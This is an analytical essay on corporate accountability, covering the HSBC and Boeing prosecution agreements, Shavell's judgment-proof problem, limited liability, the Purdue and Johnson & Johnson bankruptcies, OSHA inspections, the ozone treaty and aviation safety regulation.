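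In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC, but the department's leaders overruled them for fear of damaging the financial system. The fear had some basis, since the decision came four years after a banking crisis and the bank could have lost its American licence if convicted. But TD Bank, a large Canadian lender, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024 and stayed in business.

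The public had little chance to judge HSBC's progress. A trial judge ordered the release of a report by the monitor, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Prosecutors dismissed the charge that December. A month later HSBC entered another DPA because its traders had misused clients' confidential plans. In 2019 its Swiss private bank entered one for helping Americans evade tax.

The trading took place in 2010 and 2011 and the tax offences ended in 2010, so neither case shows that the 2012 agreement failed to change HSBC's conduct, even though they make the bank look like a repeat offender. Leaked bank reports that journalists published in 2020 are more worrying. They suggested that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after learning of suspicions about it and while the monitor was in place. HSBC replied that it had spent years overhauling its controls.

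### Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, about changes to an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the Fifth Circuit attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with those changes.

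Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement without a monitor. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but about $1.77 billion of that was compensation for its airline customers, and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors also charged one of the two employees, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Buell (2024) argues that such failures have structural causes in the largest organisations, and that governments should rely more on preventive tools, especially the design of regulation.

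The victims' families had no say in the agreement. In February 2020 the department told their representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which it later blamed on an internal miscommunication. In 2023 District Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors, but that he could not change the agreement.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, as Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, objecting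 to a diversity provision in the selection of a monitor and to the court's minor role in the process.

After President Trump took office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and in May 2025 signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report, lists a new fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing will therefore spend about 40% of the total improving its own business.

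The NPA also replaced the monitor with a consultant, whom Boeing chooses subject to the department's approval. According to Gibson Dunn, Boeing helps write the consultant's work plan, contributes to the reports, and can refuse a recommendation if it gives a reason. Boeing therefore has more influence over the consultant than a company has over a monitor. In the Gujarat experiment, checkers whom companies chose and paid greatly overstated compliance.

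In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He held that he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' petitions in March 2026. In 2023 it had called their challenge to the DPA premature, and it now held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. It also said it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

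Prosecutors defended the NPA by arguing that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) also reports that, according to Boeing's lawyer, more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. The risk of acquittal was real, since a jury had already cleared the employee. But Boeing had admitted the facts and been willing to plead guilty, which suggests that it expected to survive a conviction. The breach cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, but the deal ended the pending charge.

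### How often companies reoffend

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Public Citizen puts the share at 15% for agreements with large corporations.

These numbers do not measure the chance that a sanctioned company will offend again. If 400 companies have a record, and three of the department's 20 large settlements each year are with companies from that group, repeat offenders account for 15% of settlements, but fewer than 1% of the companies with a record return in any year. The settlements also omit undiscovered offences. If one offence in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for accounting fraud, two-thirds of the companies that reoffend once will appear to have reformed. A second settlement may also concern conduct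 that predates the first, as the HSBC case shows.

Size alone makes large companies more likely to reoffend, even if their employees are as honest as those at small ones. Suppose every employee in the country has a one-in-a-million chance each year of committing an offence that leads to a federal settlement. A company with 200,000 employees would average two settlements in ten years and have a 59% chance of at least two. A company with 50 employees would have about a one-in-eight-million chance of at least two.

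Large companies are statistically more likely to reoffend, but that does not excuse them, because their victims are harmed just the same and they can afford better controls. Size does make it hard to tell whether DPAs deter less than convictions, because DPAs go mostly to large companies, which would have more repeat offences under either approach. Conviction does not guarantee reform either, since Purdue pleaded guilty twice. A fair test would compare companies of similar size and business, or the same company's rate of offending before and after a sanction, and would date offences by when they happened.

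The Biden administration responded with a policy that disfavoured successive agreements with the same company. Public Citizen considered this too weak, but agreements fell from 24% of corporate criminal cases in Trump's first term to 16% under Biden. Prosecutions also fell, so the smaller share of agreements did not mean that more companies faced conviction.

### Enforcement policy since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department then reviewed its cases, ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early and closed about half of its open investigations under the act. The department issued new guidelines that June. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the department has continued to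 enforce the act in 2026, while the SEC had brought no new cases under it by mid-July.

The department's Criminal Division changed its general policy in May 2025. It will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its own offence, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses these conditions will usually get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and a fine 75% below the bottom of the normal range. The division imposed no monitors in 2025. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, in March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for nearly all its criminal cases, under which companies can avoid prosecution in a similar way.

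Rewarding confession can reveal hidden offences, but only while companies fear detection. The company in the earlier example gains $100 million from an offence and faces a $300 million penalty. If it reports itself and only has to hand back the gain, it ends up with nothing. If it stays silent and has a one-in-three chance of being penalised, it also ends up with nothing on average, so it has little to lose by confessing. If the chance falls to one in six, staying silent is worth $50 million on average. A government that drops investigations therefore gives companies less reason to accept its offer of leniency.

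Case counts give a mixed picture of enforcement in 2025, and each source counts different things. Gibson Dunn includes guilty pleas, deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and public declinations. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts organisations sentenced in the fiscal year ending in September. ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review* covers only the Justice Department's Fraud Section.

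| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate settlements and declinations (Gibson Dunn) | 104 | 74 |
| Money recovered (Gibson Dunn) | $8.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Organisations sentenced (U.S. Sentencing Commission) | 80 | 110 |
| Corporate actions by the Fraud Section (ArentFox Schiff) | 13 | 15 |

The rise in sentences is weak evidence about the new policy, because courts sentence companies months after prosecutors bring a case, and Biden was president for nearly four months of the 2025 fiscal year. The fall in Gibson Dunn's count from 104 to 74 is more relevant, but that count also includes older investigations, and it was only 83 in 2023. Paul, Weiss found 34 settlements and declinations in 2025, less than half of Gibson Dunn's total, so the counts depend heavily on what each firm could find and chose to include.

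The decline is clearer in the sums of money involved, at least outside health care, where enforcement reached a record. Alston & Bird (2026) calculates that, excluding Boeing, the total from corporate cases in the Fraud Section's foreign-bribery and market-fraud units was more than 80% below the next lowest total in five years. A few very large cases can dominate such totals, but a fall that large would still be unusual.

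Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports that, by Public Citizen's count, the Trump administration cancelled at least 162 corporate enforcement actions across the government in its first year and halted 14 more. This spared at least 18 companies a total of $3.1 billion in penalties.

By July 2026, twelve companies had pleaded guilty to federal charges that year and at least six had reached DPAs, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by Common Dreams (2026). One of the six was Stericycle, a medical-waste company that the Justice Department had released early from a previous DPA after concluding that it had met its obligations. The second agreement may concern older conduct, but the case shows that the public may learn little about a company's record from an early release.

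Officials say they are focusing on guilty employees instead of companies. Charging those employees would answer Garrett's complaint. But the Journal found that in matters involving Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, the department charged neither the company nor any individual, even though prosecutors thought executives or managers had taken part.

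## Limited liability and bankruptcy as ways out of paying

A company can't pay more than it owns, and its owners can arrange for it to own very little. Prosecutors can therefore announce a record penalty and collect little of it. A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it may come to owe.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a shortage of assets affects a company's choices before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company has assets A, and each year its business has a probability p of causing harm H. If courts hold it liable for all of the harm, it expects to pay

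p × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. A company that owns more than H expects to pay for the full risk it creates. A company that owns less expects to pay only pA.

If a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removes the danger for $50 million a year is worthwhile for society. A company worth $20 billion would pay for it, since it would otherwise expect to pay $100 million a year in damages. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year and skips the precaution. The precaution saves money only for companies worth more than $5 billion.

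The smaller company may also run a plant that leaves society worse off. If the plant earns $30 million a year before any accident, the company expects to keep $20 million after damages, while the expected loss to society as a whole is $70 million. The company also gains nothing by making a disaster less severe unless it can get the harm below $1 billion. Reducing the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion would leave its expected payment at $10 million.

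The company would still take cheap precautions. It would spend $4 million a year to halve the risk, for example, because that would save it $5 million in expected damages. Shavell also showed that the incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless, than under strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was. Suppose halving the risk costs $6 million. Under strict liability the company would not do it, because it would still save only $5 million in expected damages. Under a negligence rule that requires this precaution, the company would take it, because doing so removes all its liability and saves $10 million. But the court then has to know what a careful company would have done, and hardly anyone outside the industry knew that about PFOA.

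### Limited liability and subsidiaries

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't normally owe the company's debts. If a company with $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, the victims bear the other $9 billion, even if the shareholders are rich.

The usual defence of limited liability is that it makes raising capital easier. Few people would buy shares in a company they do not run if they could lose their house over an accident at one of its plants. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or asking the owner for a personal guarantee, but a family whose water a company pollutes never had a chance to negotiate terms.

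Owners can limit the assets available to victims in several ways. A company can put its most dangerous business into a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it owns, so that it has limited liability as a shareholder. It can also borrow against its assets, which gives the lenders a claim on those assets ahead of victims. A company with $1 billion in assets and $800 million of such debt has only $200 million left for damages. Owners can also dissolve the company. Hansmann and Kraakman report in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that American states commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after dissolution, while many hazards stay hidden for longer.

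Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder pay the company's debts, but only in exceptional cases. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable under the Superfund law, which lets the EPA charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. Some appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the polluting site.

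The ruling changed the law only in the parts of the country where courts had not already used a narrow test. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference to measure how protecting parent companies affected pollution. They compared plants in the two groups of regions, adjusting for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste onto or into the ground than the comparison plants. The protected parents' plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Their output did not measurably rise, so the extra waste seems to have come from taking less care.

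The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. But the 5–9% effect is modest, and most pollution control evidently survived the ruling. The study can't measure the effect of limited liability as a whole, since parents had some protection before 1998 and some liability afterwards. Akey and Appel also list EPA claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

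### Should shareholders pay?

Hansmann and Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should pay any damages the company can't, each in proportion to their shareholding. They would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company.

In the chemical plant example, assume the $1 billion company has no debts. An investor with $10,000 of its shares owns one part in 100,000. If the disaster happened, he would lose his investment and owe another $90,000, his part of the $9 billion shortfall. At a 1% yearly chance, that extra liability costs him an average of $900 a year, so he would pay much less for the shares unless the managers took the $50 million precaution. This would give investors a reason to care about harm that now falls on strangers.

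The $90,000 bill also shows why the idea alarms people. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that its merits depend on facts that are hard to establish, and conclude only that defenders of limited liability should have to justify it. Collecting would also be difficult, because a large company has many thousands of shareholders, and suing each for a small sum could cost more than it brought in. Investors could also hold their shares through foreign companies. These objections are much weaker when one parent company or one family owns all the shares, so the case for the reform is strongest for those companies.

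In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki doubted that even radical reforms would work. He compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. A business can split into one company that takes the risks and owns little, and another that owns the valuable assets. He imagined an Exxon that sold everything it owned, leased it all back, and paid the proceeds to its shareholders. It would operate as before but have nothing left to pay for an oil spill. He argued that because computers had made the necessary record-keeping cheap, competition would push one large company after another into such arrangements until liability no longer mattered.

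White, in *Corporate judgment proofing*, looked for this trend in the accounts of public companies and did not find it. According to Schwarcz's summary of the data in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, the median company's assets stayed at about 1.75 times its liabilities, and the amount of liability insurance companies carried did not change significantly between 1981 and 1995. A company that expected to escape its debts would have less reason to buy insurance. However, these accounts combine each parent company with its subsidiaries, so they can't show whether assets moved between them.

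Schwarcz objects that selling assets does not make a company judgment-proof, because it receives cash in return. Victims lose only if the cash then leaves the company, usually as payments to shareholders. He thought that taxes, bad publicity and existing law would generally deter this. For example, courts can recover assets that an insolvent company has given away. In a later rejoinder to LoPucki, he allowed that judgment proofing might occur but thought it unlikely to end liability.

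Liability has not died in the 30 years since LoPucki's article. Volkswagen and the American tobacco companies have paid tens of billions of dollars or more, and investors still own shares in them. But Schwarcz was right about where to look for ways of avoiding payment. If owners can take out a company's profits before most of the victims sue, the company does not need to lease back its refineries to keep money out of the victims' reach.

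### Purdue Pharma

The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin. The FDA had approved the drug with an unsupported claim about abuse on its label. In 2007 Purdue's affiliate Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and admitted falsely marketing it as having a lower risk of addiction, abuse and withdrawal than competing painkillers. The company and three executives paid about $635 million, and nobody went to prison. Purdue Pharma could keep selling to government health programmes because its affiliate was convicted instead.

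Purdue paid the Sacklers about $10.7 billion from 2008 to 2018, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026). The family says nearly half went to taxes owed on the business's behalf, which would leave the family with a little over $5 billion. Whatever the reason for these payments, they reduced the company's assets, A in Shavell's formula, and so reduced the penalty it could expect for further misconduct.

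Facing thousands of lawsuits, Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and agreed to a second guilty plea in 2020. It admitted using a programme of paid talks to pay doctors to prescribe its opioids, and paying a medical records company to send doctors information that encouraged more prescriptions. It also admitted falsely telling the DEA that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market. The charges covered conduct after the first plea, so Purdue is a much clearer case of corporate recidivism than HSBC.

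Purdue's criminal penalties totaled $5.5 billion, a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture. The government agreed to collect $225 million of this, or about 4%, according to Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026). It had good reason, because collecting more would have left less money for states, towns and victims. But the full penalty will not deter a company that expects to pay so little of it. Prosecutors charged no owner or executive in the second case.

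In return for the Sacklers' contribution, the plan that a bankruptcy judge approved in 2021 would have ended opioid lawsuits against them, even those brought by people who objected. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that bankruptcy law does not allow this without the claimants' consent. The dissenters warned that the decision would deprive opioid victims of the compensation they had negotiated.

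That did not happen, although the victims waited longer. Under the new plan, creditors could keep their right to sue the Sacklers if they accepted a smaller payment (Bloomberg Government, *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles*, 2025). The family's maximum contribution rose from about $6 billion to $7 billion. At a return of 8% a year, $6 billion in June 2024 would have grown to about $6.9 billion by May 2026, when the plan took effect, so most of the increase only made up for the delay. The ruling's more lasting benefit was that nobody had to give up a claim against the family without consenting.

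The plan provides about $7.4 billion in cash. The Sacklers paid $1.5 billion at once and have 15 years to pay another $5.5 billion. If they pay it in equal yearly instalments, their $7 billion total is worth about $4.6 billion today at the same 8% return. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue in April 2026. When lawyers told her that the family needed time to sell other businesses, she replied, "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now."

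Up to $865 million will go to individuals, who can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Some may get nothing because they can't find prescriptions from more than 20 years ago. Lawyers and other professionals have received over $1 billion. Mulvihill also reports that the claims that named a sum totaled more than $40 trillion. That is more than the American economy produces in a year, so the total is a poor measure of the real damage.

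Purdue's business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a new company in which the Sacklers have no stake. Knoa does not have to maximise profits, and it operates under an injunction and an independent monitor. The bankruptcy therefore changed the business more than the 2007 conviction had, but it came after an epidemic linked to more than 900,000 deaths since 1999. Many other companies and illegal drugs also contributed to that epidemic.

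### The case for bankruptcy

Defenders of bankruptcy argue that Purdue's victims would have done worse without it, and bankruptcy did not cause the company's shortage of money. Suppose 10,000 people each have a valid claim for $1 million against a company with $1 billion. If they sue separately, the first 1,000 to win will take everything and the other 9,000 will get nothing. A bankruptcy court halts the lawsuits and can divide the money equally, so that each person gets $100,000. It can also set money aside for people who have been exposed to a product but are not yet ill.

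Separate trials also use up the money that victims are competing for. Davis Polk, Purdue's own law firm, says in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026) that the bankruptcy kept a "tsunami of litigation" from destroying the company's value, and that more than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the final plan. But creditors who had already waited six years might well have accepted a plan they thought unfair.

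Bankruptcy has drawbacks even when a company can't pay. It stops the trials in which juries hear evidence and set damages, and a company gains from delay if claimants are old or ill. But if the alternative is that the first claimants to sue take most of the money, most victims are probably better off with a bankruptcy court. This argument is much weaker when a company has enough money to pay everyone.

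### The Texas two-step

Johnson & Johnson (J&J), one of the world's largest health care companies, had enough money to pay the claims against it. Tens of thousands of people claimed that asbestos in its talc-based baby powder had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos. J&J says that its talc was safe and contained no asbestos. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.7 billion. An appeals court cut this to $2.1 billion, which J&J paid with interest in 2021.

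In October 2021 J&J tried a manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step. The first step used a Texas law that allows a company to divide itself in two and choose which part gets which assets and debts. J&J's consumer business did this and put the talc claims into a new company called LTL Management. The second step came two days later, when LTL filed for bankruptcy. This halted the talc lawsuits, while J&J and the consumer business carried on as usual without filing themselves.

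If the division had left LTL with nothing, J&J could have been accused of cheating its creditors. J&J and the consumer business therefore promised to fund LTL's talc debts up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that, because of this promise, LTL was not in financial distress and so had not filed for bankruptcy in good faith.

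LTL filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the first case was formally dismissed, with a smaller funding promise and a proposed settlement of $8.9 billion over 25 years. A bankruptcy judge in New Jersey dismissed the second case in July because LTL was still not in enough financial distress.

J&J made its third attempt in September 2024, this time in Texas, through another new company, Red River Talc. It offered about $8 billion in present value and said that 83% of claimants had voted for the deal. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it. He found serious faults in the vote, including that many claimants had too little time to respond. He also held that the plan would release other companies from claims without the claimants' consent, which the Purdue ruling did not allow.

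J&J decided not to appeal and went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts. It reversed about $7 billion it had set aside for the settlement. By the end of 2025 more than 67,000 people were suing. That December a Baltimore jury awarded one woman with mesothelioma more than $1.5 billion, nearly all of it punitive damages, and J&J said it would appeal.

J&J could argue that its settlement would have treated claimants more equally than trials do. It had won nearly all the ovarian cancer cases that went to trial, so many people who now insist on a jury may receive nothing. But a solvent company can offer a settlement without bankruptcy. Bankruptcy added the power to stop trials and bind people who refused the offer.

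The outcome also depends on where a company files. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, used the same method to move its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall. Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina, where the federal appeals court makes such cases harder to dismiss. In 2025 Bestwall was still in bankruptcy, and the asbestos lawsuits had been on hold for nearly eight years, although Georgia-Pacific could afford to pay.

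### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can guarantee that money will be available even if the company's own assets are not. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examined the usual insurance requirement, under which a company's assets and insurance together must reach a set amount.

If the chemical company with $1 billion has to be able to pay $10 billion, it must buy $9 billion of insurance. At a 1% annual risk, a fair premium is $90 million a year. Risking its own $1 billion costs it another $10 million a year on average, so it now bears the full expected cost of $100 million a year. A plant that earns only $30 million a year is no longer worth running.

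The company will also take the $50 million precaution if the insurer can check that it has removed the danger, because the insurer then no longer needs to charge a premium and the company saves $100 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the precaution saves the company only the $10 million, as before. Insurance can even make the company less careful. If the policy covered the whole $10 billion, the company would have nothing of its own at stake and would skip the $4 million precaution it used to take.

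The state could instead require the company to have at least $10 billion in assets. This would keep the company's own money at risk, but it would also exclude companies that could easily afford the $100 million a year that their plants cost society on average. Shavell therefore prefers compulsory insurance when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and thinks an asset requirement may be better when they can't. Hansmann and Kraakman consider compulsory insurance inferior to making shareholders liable.

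Compulsory insurance only works if insurers can estimate the risk and are willing to cover it, which is harder for a new technology such as AI, with few past losses to learn from. LoPucki adds that deliberate wrongdoing is generally uninsurable, because a company that could insure against the cost of its own misconduct would have less reason to avoid it. Compulsory insurance is therefore best suited to dangers like oil spills and explosions, where an inspector can check the valves and the company doesn't want an accident. It would have done little about Purdue, which profited from the sales practices that caused the harm.

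## Where law stopped or reduced the harm

Researchers can estimate how many injuries the law prevents by comparing companies that officials inspected with similar companies that they did not. California's workplace safety agency made this comparison possible by choosing some of its inspections at random.

### Random inspections in California

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

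Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others. The cost of injuries, measured by medical bills and compensation for lost wages, fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 over roughly five years. Their injury data came from insurance claims, not inspectors' records. Inspected employers might have discouraged workers from claiming, but a cut finger is easier to hide than an injury that needs surgery, and hiding only inexpensive injuries could not have reduced costs by 26%.

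Inspected companies were no more likely to close, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales and no damage to credit ratings. A sample this size could miss a small loss, but the result is evidence against the claim that safety inspections do serious economic damage. Meta-analyses of corporate deterrence have conflicting results on inspections, and this result supports the more favourable ones.

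Publicity can extend the effect to uninspected companies. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to measure how neighbouring employers responded.

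After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell as well. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers feared a costly reaction from their own workers, such as demands for safer conditions. Publicity would probably do less to reduce harm to people who have no dealings with the company.

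### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), CFCs drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting, but higher up, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone over and over.

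DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ran advertisements in 1975 promising to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. DuPont was putting the burden of proof on its critics, much as the lead industry had done 50 years earlier. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway, but other uses kept growing. Around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

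British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone was thinning sharply over Antarctica each spring. According to NASA, the year's lowest ozone reading fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

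Money helps explain DuPont's change of position. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and DuPont was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) treats the decision as a regulatory strategy.

A cap can raise producers' profits. If an industry sells 100 units at $1.00 each and they cost $0.90 each to make, its profit is $10. If a treaty halves sales and the price rises to $1.50, its profit is $30. Congress's tax on CFCs, which began in 1990, captured part of this windfall.

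But the profit motive does not explain the timing. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than two weeks later an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. New evidence had appeared in those three weeks, while DuPont's commercial prospects had hardly changed. By contrast, DuPont kept using PFOA, whose dangers outsiders knew almost nothing about.

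The US government also had good reason to act. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) reports official estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, but a tenth of the lower figure would still have exceeded the cost.

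### Compliance and its gaps

The treaty gave governments reasons to join and comply. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped them pay for the change. Members also tightened the limits as the science improved, and industrial countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996. The World Meteorological Organization's statement *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has since ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat (2026), which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

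The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) showed that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

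In this case, outsiders could measure the air instead of relying on companies' or governments' reports. But detection took about six years, and scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because many regions have no monitoring station nearby. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations but could not agree. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Measured emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, still exceed what countries report. Members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

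The treaty also permits production of ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6% escaped, compared with an assumed 0.5%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Most of that damage would occur without anyone breaching the treaty.

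Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost every participating country met its initial target, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

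The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NASA attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which created ideal conditions for ozone loss.

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure because it depends less on the weather. Since about 2000, the amount in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared (IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025)). The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak, according to a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

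The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH reports a later estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic hole. Law stopped nearly all of the practice within a generation, but it could not recall what companies had already sold. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFCs, which last for decades in the air, so by either estimate Antarctic recovery will take about 80 years from the treaty's adoption.

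### Commercial aviation

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer.

Aviation law puts the burden of proof on the company, a requirement that makers of leaded gasoline did not face in 1923. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets safety rules. Airlines, pilots and individual aircraft also need official approval.

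Once an aircraft is in service, officials learn from accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates their causes and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator within the Department of Transportation, decides whether to require those changes. Congress made the board fully independent of the department in the 1970s because the board may have to criticise the FAA. The law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, which deprives victims of evidence that could help them but makes companies and crews less afraid to cooperate.

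Accidents are now too rare to reveal every danger, so regulators also collect reports of narrow escapes. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA began a system for pilots and others to report such events confidentially. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. After the TWA crash the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

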